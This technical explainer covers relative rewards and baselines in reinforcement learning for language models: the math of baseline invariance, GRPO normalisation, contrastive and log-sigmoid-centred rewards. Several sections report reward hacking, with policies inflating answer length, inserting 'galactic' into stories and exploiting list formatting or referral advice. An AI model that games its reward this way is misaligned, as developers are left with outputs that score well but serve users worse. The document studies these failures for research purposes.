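# Rewarding improvement over a fixed baseline instead of absolute quality

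## What a relative reward is

A relative reward is a training signal that depends on how an AI system's output compares with a reference, not only on the output's own quality. Suppose a language model answers the question "Why is the sky blue?" and a judge, either a person or another model, scores the answer 7 out of 10. The judge gives 5 out of 10 to the answer the model wrote before this round of training, so the new answer is 2 points better. When asked to choose between the two, the judge picks the new one, which counts as a win. A developer could train the model on the 7, which is an absolute reward, or on the +2 or the win, which are both relative.

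These signals soon come apart. If the model goes on to write an answer worth 9, its score rises to 9 and its margin to +4, but a win is still just a win. On an easier question, where the untrained model already scored 8, another 7 would be a point short and a loss. ("Untrained" here means only that the model has not yet had the training in question. It has usually learned from a great deal of text already.)

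The baseline is the score that an output has to beat. If that score belongs to a particular output, such as the untrained model's answer, that output is called the reference output. A naive baseline comes from a simple or untrained procedure, is set before training starts, and does not change.

### How reinforcement trains a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to probabilities it computes. Together, these probabilities determine how likely the model is to produce each possible output for a given prompt. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs in this way is called a policy.

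In each round of training, the training program draws prompts from a stored collection, and the policy samples one or more outputs for each. A scoring rule gives each output a numerical reward. An update algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, ran 200 such rounds with 32 prompts per round and 16 responses per prompt, or about 100,000 responses in all. The update usually weights each output by its advantage, which is its reward minus the reward expected for that prompt. Subtracting the expected reward steadies learning without changing its goal.

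A program can often check answers in mathematics or code and supply the reward, but it can't check whether an explanation is clear or a story is good. For tasks like these, developers train a reward model, which learns from human or AI judgements to score outputs. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, describes an early version of this method. Hired labelers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model to predict those preferences, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts.

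They also added a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the starting model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives the resulting goal in a form equivalent to this:

maximise  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the output, r the reward, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. E is an average over prompts and the policy's outputs. The KL term is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the same outputs. An output that is ten times as probable as it was under the starting model therefore adds about 2.3β to the penalty, and one whose probability hasn't changed adds nothing. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model, while a small β lets it move further away to increase reward. The penalty is less widely used than it was. Lambert observes that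 many developers who train reasoning models on checkable answers now switch it off.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The penalty exists because a reward model imitates human judgement imperfectly. Training optimises the model's score, a proxy reward that only approximates the quality developers want. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises this score by exploiting the reward model's errors while the quality they want stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward may score well on new prompts too, because the flaw is in the score itself.

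Length is the standard example. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that policies most often exploit writing style and especially length. A reward model combines several qualities into one number and weights them imperfectly, and adding words is an easy way to raise that number. In one experiment in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training against a reward model increased the average answer of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343 on a chat benchmark. Training with a modified reward that discouraged needless length raised the same model's benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 while keeping the average answer almost the same length, at 1,178 tokens.

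The damage can be much worse than padding. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained another small model, Gemma2-2B, on raw reward-model scores. After one pass through the data, average answer length had risen from 899 to 2,008. The proxy reward kept rising, but a separate judge that corrected for length preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's only 0.1% of the time. A policy can also exploit weaknesses other than length. When Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write short stories, nearly all of the stories ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

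### A learned score has no natural zero

Most reward models learn from comparisons, and the usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of one output being preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust its scores until these probabilities match the judges' recorded choices as closely as possible.

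Adding a number C to the score of every output for a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences, because the two Cs cancel in the difference (r(x, y₁) + C) − (r(x, y₂) + C). Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that C can be different for each prompt. A reward model that scores two answers 7 and 5 makes the same predictions as one that scores them 107 and 105, and no number of comparisons between answers to the same prompt could tell the two models apart. Comparisons do determine the gaps between scores. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, states the general result that where Bradley–Terry scores exist, they are unique up to an added constant. They don't exist in every case. If judges tend to prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₃ to y₁, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

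Unlike a person's rating out of 10, a score from this kind of reward model has no upper or lower limit, and a 7 might be excellent for one prompt and poor for the next. The InstructGPT researchers shifted their reward model's scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. This sets an overall level, but a single shift cannot correct for differences between prompts. Subtracting the score of a reference output for the same prompt can, because whatever the model has added for that prompt appears in both scores and cancels out. The result is the centred reward, r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref), where zero means the output is as good as the reference. Wang and colleagues stress that this matters once scores are capped or otherwise transformed non-linearly, since the effect of the transformation depends on each score's value.

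### Where the baseline comes from

Relative rewards differ in where the baseline comes from and in the arithmetic used to compare a score with it. A developer can largely choose the two separately.

The simplest baseline is a fixed naive output, which can be a model's unaided answer, an answer based on a basic search, or a stock phrase. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled answers from the starting model before reinforcement learning, scored them, and subtracted their mean score from the score of the policy's later answer to the same prompt. In *s3*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to search for documents for a second, frozen model that writes the answers. Their reward is the accuracy of the answer written from the searcher's documents, minus the accuracy of the answer written from the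 top three results for the user's original question. To train for harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference output.

Other baselines change as the policy learns. Baldo and colleagues compared each response with the average score of the policy's current responses to the same prompt. Three responses that score 3, 5 and 10 have a mean of 6, so they receive −3, −1 and +4. Lambert describes a variant that leaves each response out of its own baseline. The response that scores 10 would then be compared with the mean of the other two, which is 4, and receive +6. In both versions the average rises as the policy improves, so a response that stood out early in training may be below average by the end.

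The baseline can also be the policy's earlier attempt at the same task. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method in which a model answers a question and then tries again. The second attempt earns a bonus of α · (r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two attempts and α is a constant, ideally above 1. If a right answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the bonus is +α when the model corrects a wrong answer, −α when it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 when both attempts are right or both are wrong.

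Finally, the policy can face a live opponent. In Direct Nash Optimization, a method that Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented and tested, the reward of a response is its expected win rate against fresh samples from the current policy:

r_t(x, y) = E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)],  with y′ drawn from π_t

Here t is the training round, and the opponent changes whenever the policy does. P can be any pattern of preferences, so the method can handle circular preferences, which Bradley–Terry scores cannot represent. The average over opponents is hard to compute in practice, so Tsai and colleagues approximated it using a judge model's ratings of a few samples and one answer from a stronger model.

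### How the comparison becomes a number

Most of the examples so far use a plain difference, but a ratio suits quantities with a true zero, such as time. *CUDA-L1* (2025), which trains a model to write faster code for graphics processors, divides a reference program's running time by the generated program's, so code that runs twice as fast scores 2. Ratios make little sense for Bradley–Terry scores, since adding 100 to both scores changes the ratio from 7/5 to 107/105 without changing how the two answers compare.

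Developers can also cap the comparison. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) starts from a similar speed-up ratio, takes its logarithm (which turns the ratio into a difference) and clips the result at the value for a 16-fold speed-up, so code faster than that gets no extra reward. For reward-model scores, the cap is usually a smooth curve that produces a saturating reward, which rises quickly near the baseline and levels off above it. Fu and colleagues used σ(r − r_ref), which by the Bradley–Terry formula is also the predicted chance that the output beats the reference.

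A win or loss records which output was better but not by how much. Averaging wins and losses over many outputs gives a win rate, and the model or fixed set of outputs being compared against is called the opponent. A judge can decide the winner pairwise, by seeing both outputs and picking the better one, or pointwise, by scoring each output alone and choosing the one with the higher score.

A relative reward can also use rank to compare an output with several references at once. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) set an output's reward to the share of the starting model's samples that score no higher than it does. They call this reward absolute because the method can learn from single outputs rather than pairs, but it still depends on what the starting model wrote. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) ranks each output among 25 that the policy has just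 produced for the same prompt, so the baseline moves as the policy changes.

The answers that scored 7 and 9 in the opening example show how much each form retains. The reference scores 5. For the rank, suppose the starting model wrote ten answers, with eight scoring 7 or less and none above 9.

| Form of comparison | Answer scored 7 | Answer scored 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | +2 | +4 |
| Ratio | 1.4 | 1.8 |
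| Capped difference, σ(r − r_ref) | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Win or loss | 1 | 1 |
| Rank among ten starting answers | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Going from 7 to 9 doubles the difference, adds about a tenth to the capped version and adds nothing to the win.

### What developers hope to gain

One advantage of a baseline is that it might cancel out the difficulty of the prompt. *Compute Aligned Training* gives the example of a reward of 5.0, which could be a spectacular success on a hard prompt and a mediocre failure on an easy one. Comparing each output with others for the same prompt would distinguish the two cases.

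Another aim is to assign credit correctly. Jiang and colleagues object that when a single reward covers both searching and answering, it is hard to tell whether the search has improved. They freeze the answering model and subtract the score a naive search would have achieved, aiming to reward only what the trained searcher added.

The most ambitious hope for relative rewards is that they will limit reward hacking. Shen and colleagues expect that subtracting a baseline will make training more robust to the reward model's errors. Wang and colleagues expect the cap to help. Once an output scores well above the reference, a higher score adds little reward, so training pushes the policy less toward the extreme scores where the reward model is least reliable.

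## When subtracting a baseline changes nothing

A student who wants the highest possible mark and one who wants to beat last year's class average by as much as possible should study in exactly the same way, because last year's average is already settled. Likewise, a policy rewarded for its score minus a fixed baseline should act exactly as if it were rewarded for the score alone.

The proof needs one condition. The baseline b(x) may depend on the prompt x, but not on the output that the policy goes on to produce. For any policy,

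E[r(x, y) − b(x)] = E[r(x, y)] − E[b(x)]

The last term is an average over prompts alone, and the training program draws those from a stored collection, so the term has the same value for every policy. Subtracting it lowers every policy's average reward by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. This also holds with a KL penalty, since the subtraction doesn't change the penalty.

Training doesn't jump straight to the best policy, however. It moves the model's weights a little at a time along the gradient, the direction in which average reward rises fastest. For a single prompt, the gradient is

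∇E[r(x, y)] = E[r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x)]

Here ∇log π(y | x) is the direction that makes output y more likely. A program can estimate the right-hand side by sampling outputs and multiplying each one's direction by its reward. Subtracting the baseline removes this amount from the average:

E[b(x) · ∇log π(y | x)] = b(x) · Σ π(y | x) · ∇log π(y | x) = b(x) · Σ ∇π(y | x) = b(x) · ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible outputs. The second step uses the identity ∇log π = ∇π / π, and the third uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. The average update is therefore the same with or without a baseline. The baseline changes only the variance, which is how widely updates from individual samples scatter around that average.

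### Two answers and four baselines

Suppose a policy can give only two answers to a prompt, one scored 7 and the other 9, and gives each half the time. Its only adjustable weight is the log-odds of the better answer. Then ∇log π is +0.5 for the answer scored 9 and −0.5 for the answer scored 7. The update is ∇log π multiplied by the difference between the reward and the baseline, and a positive update makes the better answer more likely.

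| Baseline | Update after sampling the 9 | Update after sampling the 7 | Average update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | +4.5 | −3.5 | +0.5 | 4 |
| 6 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 1 |

With a baseline of 6, both answers beat it, so whichever one the policy samples becomes more likely. The answer that scores 9 becomes more likely on average only because its update is three times as large. With a baseline of 10, both answers score below it, so whichever one the policy samples becomes less likely. The average update is still +0.5, so beating the baseline has no special value here.

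The baseline of 8 is the policy's expected reward for the prompt, so r − b is the advantage. In this example, every sample moves the policy in the right direction. With more than two answers some scatter remains, but the expected reward is still a common baseline. Most of the methods below estimate this expected reward.

### Four ways to choose the number

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the family of algorithms called REINFORCE. Each weight changes by

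Δw = α · (r − b) · ∂log π / ∂w

where α is the learning rate. Williams proved that with a constant α the average change is α times the gradient of expected reward, provided that b is independent of the sampled output. One suitable baseline is a running average of past rewards. Williams noted that the theory gave no grounds for preferring one baseline to another, although researchers generally believed that comparing rewards with such an average worked better.

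In *self-critical sequence training*, the baseline is the score of the model's own greedy output, which it writes by picking the most probable word at every step. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, used it to train models that describe pictures. The reward was CIDEr, a score for how well a caption matches captions written by people. Training made a sampled caption more likely if it scored higher than the greedy one and less likely if it scored lower. This raised a model's CIDEr score from 90.9 to 106.3. Most of that gain probably came from training on CIDEr rather than from the greedy baseline, since MIXER, an earlier method that learns its baseline, reached 104.9.

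The greedy caption improves as the policy does, so this baseline changes during training. The proof still holds, as Rennie and colleagues point out, because at each update b doesn't depend on which caption the program samples. The program must also treat b as a constant when it computes the gradient. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) states this rule for another baseline drawn from the policy's own samples, the leave-one-out average.

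Lambert explains that the average covers only the other samples for the prompt because this makes the baseline independent of the output being scored, which keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) applied this baseline to language models and compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard algorithm. PPO trains a second network, called a value model, to predict expected reward. Leave-one-out training needs no value model, and it did better than PPO on every dataset and model they tried.

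Leave-one-out rewards also show why it matters that the baseline is treated as a constant. Each sample has the same expected reward as the others, so the average relative reward is zero for every policy, and maximizing that average directly could not improve the policy. When the relative reward is used only to weight updates, it still steers the policy towards higher absolute reward.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, replaces the value model with the mean reward of a whole group of answers to the same question. Each answer now counts towards its own baseline, which seems to break the rule. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, show that the damage is only a change of scale. With G answers in the group,

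r_i − (mean of all G) = ((G − 1) / G) · (r_i − mean of the others)

In the earlier example of responses scored 3, 5 and 10, the best response received +4 against the group mean and +6 against the mean of the other two. Using the group mean shrinks every advantage to two-thirds of its size, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

### Why dividing by the spread is different

GRPO in its original form has one more step. After subtracting the group mean, it divides by the group's standard deviation, s:

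A_i = (r_i − mean) / s

Unlike rescaling by a constant, dividing by s changes the relative weight of prompts, because s differs from prompt to prompt. Liu and colleagues pointed out that questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong have a small s, so the division gives them extra weight. They called this a question-level difficulty bias and proposed a version without the division, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right").

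*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, illustrates the effect with a group of eight answers that splits 7–1. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the standard deviation s is about 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an even split. Dividing by s therefore triples the advantages in the 7–1 group but only doubles them in the even one. The guide concludes that GRPO gives its strongest signal on questions that are almost decided. That is true of single answers, since the odd one out gets a very large advantage, but not of the group's combined update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for right-or-wrong rewards this update is proportional to s with the division and to s² without it. The even split produces the larger update in both cases, but the division shrinks its lead over the 7–1 split from about 2.3 times to 1.5 times.

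The division changes the goal of training. Let p be the policy's chance of answering a question correctly. Without the division, training raises the average of p over all questions. Bay and Yearick show that with the division and large groups, training raises the average of 2·arcsin(√p), a result they credit to earlier work. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) also finds that GRPO's goal is close to arcsin(√p). The slope of 2·arcsin(√p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so a small gain in accuracy has a weight of 2 on a question with a 50% success rate and about 4.6 on one with a 5% or 95% success rate.

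Suppose an update could raise one question's success rate from 50% to 53%, or another's from 5% to 7%, but not both. The first option is better for average accuracy, with a gain of 3 points against 2, while the second is better for the arcsine goal, with a gain of 0.085 against 0.060. If the model could answer every question perfectly, both goals would lead to that result. They lead to different results when improving on some questions lowers accuracy on others, or when training stops early.

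To estimate the size of the effect, Bay and Yearick used 215,608 math problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In the large-group limit, division raises the share of the training signal that comes from extreme problems (below 10% or above 90% success) from 13.9% to 24.7%. With groups of eight, a common size, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0% in their simulation. The same simulation suggests that the bias can help. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the problems reached a 99% success rate with division and 88% without it. However, each simulated problem had its own separate weight, so the simulation leaves out the case where the choice of goal matters most, when progress on one problem comes at the expense of another.

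Liu and colleagues trained real language models and found that Dr. GRPO kept reasoning performance about the same while making wrong answers much shorter. But Dr. GRPO also removes a second division, by the length of each answer. That division spreads a wrong answer's penalty over its tokens, so a 1,000-token mistake gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of a 100-token one. The shorter answers most likely come from removing this second division, and the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the first.

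When all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, and some training programs drop the group. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the estimated advantages in the remaining groups are systematically off, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error without removing it. For example, if the policy answers a question correctly 5% of the time, dropping groups of eight that contain no right answers leaves groups with an average success rate of about 15%. The baseline is then too high, and right answers get too little credit. If the program moves on to another question after dropping a group, nothing is lost overall, since that group would have contributed no update. But if it keeps resampling the same question until it gets a mixed group, it gives that question extra weight.

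### What a harmless baseline can still change

The proof concerns the average update. A training run is a single sequence of random updates, and each one changes which outputs the policy samples next. Chung, Thomas and colleagues showed in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) that a baseline can influence where such a sequence ends up.

In one experiment, researchers trained a policy to choose among three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy initially chose the worst option about 88% of the time and the best less than 1%. The researchers compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the value that minimises variance. Both gave the same average update and the same variance. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best option, but some runs with the lower one settled on the option worth 0.7.

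The cause is the effect seen earlier with the baseline of 6. When the baseline is low, most sampled options beat it, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just tried. It can settle on a mediocre option before it has tried the best one often enough. A high baseline makes the policy less likely to repeat its recent choices, which slows learning but keeps it trying alternatives. In a simpler test with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs got stuck on the option with reward 0, and larger steps made this more common.

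These failures occurred with natural policy gradient, which in this setting divides each update by the probability of the chosen option, so rare choices cause large changes. But Chung and colleagues proved a convergence result for ordinary policy gradient on the two-option problem. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), which also studied the natural version, found that the expected-reward baseline helps mainly by making updates less aggressive. The variance remained unbounded with or without the baseline, so variance reduction could not explain the benefit.

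A good baseline may help language models less. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few sensible continuations, so its updates are already fairly stable. When they varied a PPO setting that trades variance against bias, the value with the most variance and the least bias produced the highest reward.

### Contrastive rewards

The contrastive rewards of Shen and colleagues, which subtract the mean score of k stored answers from the starting model, meet the condition of the proof exactly. The reward is

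r(x, y) − (1/k) · Σ r(x, y_j),  where y₁ … y_k are the stored answers

The stored mean depends only on the prompt, so subtracting it should leave the goal unchanged. Yet Shen and colleagues claim that the subtraction encourages improvement over the baseline, reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable, and adjusts for difficulty.

Their argument rests on a theorem about a simplified case in which rewards are 0 or 1. Let r* be an answer's true quality, c₀ the chance that the reward model gives a bad answer a 1, and c₁ the chance that it gives a good answer a 0. Their Theorem 3.1 states that

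E[r − r_base] = (1 − c₀ − c₁) · P(r ≠ r_base) · (2P(r* = 1) − 1)

They read the middle factor as an incentive to write answers that differ substantially from the baseline answer.

The theorem is wrong. Suppose the reward model makes no mistakes, training has not yet begun, and 80% of answers are good. The policy and the starting model are then identical, so the expected difference between their rewards is 0, but the formula gives 1 × 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.192. The proof wrongly assumes that the two rewards are equally likely to agree whether the policy's answer is good or bad. In this example, they agree 80% of the time when the policy's answer is good and 20% when it is bad.

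A correct version is easy to derive. Let q be the share of the policy's answers that are good and q_base the share for the starting model. If the reward model makes errors at the same rates on both, then

E[r − r_base] = (1 − c₀ − c₁) · (q − q_base)

Errors shrink the reward for improvement by the same factor with or without a baseline, because E[r] = c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁) · q and subtracting a constant doesn't change the coefficient of q. If both error rates are 10%, raising q from 50% to 60% adds 0.08 to the expected reward either way. Subtracting the baseline therefore adds no incentive to improve, and it doesn't discount unreliable prompts any further.

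The experiments nevertheless favoured contrastive rewards. Shen and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 7B, an early open model, with contrastive rewards and another with plain PPO, then compared their answers. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and three people decided by majority vote when its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. On harmlessness, contrastive rewards won 32.4% of comparisons, tied 52.9% and lost 14.7%. With about 100 prompts, that is roughly 33 wins to 15 losses, a gap that chance would seldom produce.

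The other results are harder to interpret. For helpfulness, one table gives 58.0% wins and 35.0% losses, while another gives 48.0% and 29.5%. The first pair also appears as the result of a different comparison, which suggests a copying error. In the summarisation results, the wins, ties and losses against PPO add up to 103%. With a different model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, contrastive rewards scored about the same as PPO on a chat benchmark (6.90 against 6.88), but attempts to provoke harmful answers succeeded 4.3% of the time with contrastive rewards and 11.6% with PPO.

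If these gains are real, the subtraction can only have produced them by changing how training proceeds. It may make updates steadier, because PPO already subtracts its value model's prediction, and removing a known per-prompt average in advance leaves that model less to learn. The results for different values of k fit this account. On summarisation, the margin of wins over losses against PPO rose from 3 points with one stored answer to 15 with three and 28 with five. A mean of one score and a mean of five are both fixed numbers that leave the ideal policy the same, so any real effect of k must come from how training proceeds. The method also tended to help most on prompts where the starting model had scored poorly, which is compatible with the proof because the proof doesn't determine the order in which a policy improves on different prompts.

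Shen and colleagues also changed more than the baseline. They stopped dividing rewards by their running standard deviation, which they found slowed learning. They then multiplied the contrastive reward by a factor λ, the running mean of the original reward divided by the running mean of the contrastive one. This changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. If the two means were 3 and 0.5, λ would be 6, which would shift the balance as much as cutting the penalty's coefficient from 0.05 to about 0.008. Early in training, when the policy still matches the starting model, the contrastive mean is close to zero, so λ could be very large. A weaker KL penalty raises reward-model scores by itself, so the comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of subtraction.

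The proof also implies that subtracting a fixed baseline cannot remove a flaw from the reward model. If an exploit raises an output's score by 3, it also raises the score minus the baseline by 3. Baldo and colleagues trained on reward-model scores minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, and the policy still hacked the reward. In their clinical counselling task, the score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while the reward-model score kept rising. In creative writing, the benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8.

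### What breaks the invariance

The proof applies when the baseline is simply subtracted from the reward, once per prompt, and the policy cannot affect the baseline or the set of prompts. Training setups commonly violate these conditions in five ways.

The most widely used way to make the baseline matter is to apply a nonlinear transform to the difference. Suppose one style of answering always scores 7, while a riskier style scores 5 or 9.5 with equal probability. The risky style has the higher average, 7.25, and it stays ahead if you subtract the same number from every score. Under the capped reward σ(r − b) with a baseline of 6, the safe style earns 0.73 and the risky one averages 0.62, so the preference reverses. With a baseline of 10, the risky style leads again, by 0.19 to 0.05. The baseline determines which scores fall on the steep part of the curve, and methods such as PAR and LSC,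 covered in the next section, rely on this. An increasing curve doesn't change which answer to a prompt scores highest, but it does change the trade-offs between risky and safe behaviour, between prompts, and between reward and the KL penalty.

Dividing the reward by the baseline reweights prompts, much as GRPO's division does. If the reward is r / b(x), an extra point is worth 0.5 on a prompt with a baseline of 2 and 0.125 on a prompt with a baseline of 8. The ranking of answers to each prompt stays the same as long as the baseline is positive, but a policy that cannot do well on every prompt will favour those with low baselines.

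Subtracting a baseline at every step can change which policy scores best when the agent controls how long a task lasts. Subtracting b at each of T steps lowers the total reward by bT, and T depends on the policy. An agent that can earn 10 in four steps or 12 in eight should choose the 12. With a baseline of 1 per step, the totals become 6 and 4, so the shorter route scores higher. Adding a bonus at each step has the opposite effect and rewards the agent for stalling. Williams avoided the problem by assuming episodes of fixed length. Subtracting the baseline once per completed answer, regardless of its length, also avoids it.

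Subtracting a baseline can also change the agent's incentives if the agent can choose its tasks. Williams assumed that the environment selects the inputs, and E[b(x)] is constant only if the policy doesn't affect which prompts it gets. Suppose an agent can choose between an easy task, where it would score 9 against a baseline of 8, and a hard one, where it would score 6 against a baseline of 3. The absolute reward favours the easy task, but the relative reward favours the hard one. The option to decline has a similar effect if declining earns zero. An agent that would score 4 against a baseline of 5 does better to decline under the relative reward, but better to try under the absolute one. If the program instead scores a refusal like any other answer and subtracts the same baseline from it, the baseline doesn't change which option is better.

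The last exception is a baseline that the policy's own behaviour can change, such as an earlier action in the same episode. If the reward compares a second attempt with a first, training can reinforce a worse first attempt because it makes the second look better (discussed in a later section). Self-critical and group baselines also depend on the policy, but the update treats them as constants, so the policy gets no credit for lowering them.

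## Rewards that level off once the reference is beaten

A saturating reward needs a reference because a learned score has no natural zero. Suppose three reward models score the same two answers 7 and 5, 107 and 105, and 1 and −1. The models differ only by an added constant, which doesn't matter when training uses raw scores. But if a developer puts the scores through a sigmoid, the rewards become 0.999 and 0.993 in the first case, almost exactly 1 for both answers in the second, and 0.73 and 0.27 in the third. Only the third model would then reward the better answer much more than the other.

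Centring removes the constant before the rewards go through the sigmoid. If the weaker answer is the reference, all three models give centred rewards of 2 and 0, which the sigmoid maps to 0.88 and 0.5.

### Deriving the log-sigmoid reward

In 2024, Wang and colleagues derived a saturating reward from a statement of what training should achieve. They count an answer as good if a judge would prefer it to a reference output. A developer could then sample answers from the starting model, have the judge compare each one with the reference, and throw away the losers. The surviving answers would follow this distribution, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

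π_target(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(y ≻ y_ref | x)

Wang and colleagues take this as the target, and raise the last factor to the power 1/β so that they can make the selection stricter or looser. Next they look for a reward that leads training there. A standard result gives the ideal policy for any reward u under a KL penalty:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(u(x, y) / β)

The two formulas match if u is the logarithm of the chance of beating the reference. The Bradley–Terry model puts that chance at σ(r − r_ref), so the reward must be

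u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

This is the log-sigmoid-centred reward, or LSC. It can never rise above zero, but it has no lower limit.

Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. Their centred scores are about 4.6 and 6.9. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by e^2.3, or about 10. Under LSC, the factor is 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference is already good, a reader would barely notice the difference between these answers, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably detect it.

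The slope of the LSC curve is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), which is the answer's chance of losing to the reference. A small gain in r is therefore multiplied by almost 1 for a very poor answer, by 0.5 for one level with the reference, and by about 0.02 for one four points ahead.

### Choosing the reference level

The reference determines where the curve bends. A reference that is too low makes the reward level off while the answers are still mediocre. If it is too high, every answer sits on the nearly straight part of the curve, and LSC behaves like the raw score. Wang and colleagues recommend a good reference that the model can realistically match and that falls where the reward model is still informative.

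For helpfulness, they set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's own scores. To estimate it, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt and trained two small predictors, one for the mean score and one for the standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 85th percentile is about 1.04 standard deviations above the mean. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals as the reference, reasoning that an answer is safe enough if the harmlessness model scores it higher than "I can't answer that". A refusal would be a poor reference for helpfulness because almost any attempt at an answer beats it.

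Wang and colleagues tested LSC on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model. They trained it with many KL penalties and compared policies that had moved equally far from the starting model, because flattening a reward has some of the same effect as strengthening the KL penalty. At every distance, the policies trained with LSC beat the starting model more often than those trained on raw scores. This was true whether the outputs were judged by a larger reward model or by a prompted language model, neither of which had supplied the training reward.

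The LSC policies also relied less on two known shortcuts: formatting answers as lists, which the helpfulness model scored highly, and telling users to consult a doctor, lawyer or therapist, which the harmlessness model scored highly.

Centring the reward without applying the curve made no difference, as expected from the proof in the previous section. Using the curve alone, which amounts to setting the reference score to zero for every prompt, did worse than the raw reward.

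### Adding several rewards together

Developers often want answers that are both helpful and harmless, and they usually train on the sum of the two scores. A high score on one quality can then make up for a low score on the other. Suppose answer A has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each quality, while answer B has a 45% chance on helpfulness and a 99% chance on harmlessness. The centred scores add up to about 4.4 for both answers, so training on the sum does not favour A over B.

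Adding LSC rewards gives a different result, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. The product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for A and 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45 for B, so with β = 1 training raises A's probability relative to B's by a factor of about 1.8. If the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and answer, each product is the chance of beating both references, so the sum acts as a logical AND. The references also serve as weights, because lowering one makes that quality easier to satisfy and training then concentrates on the other.

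Wang and colleagues found that this helped even when reward hacking was unlikely. Best-of-k sampling draws k answers from the starting model and returns the one with the highest total reward. Summed LSC rewards picked answers that beat the starting model's median on both qualities more often than a weighted sum of raw scores did, even though the researchers had tuned the weights. Best-of-k sampling involves no training, so they attribute most of this gain to the AND effect.

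In a related method, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) transformed the harmlessness score r and left the helpfulness score unchanged (*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*). Above a threshold of zero, the reward is log(r + 1), which rises more slowly as r grows. Below zero, it is 2r, which doubles the penalty for harmful answers. Excluding ties, the resulting model won 75% of comparisons with an ordinary model on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.

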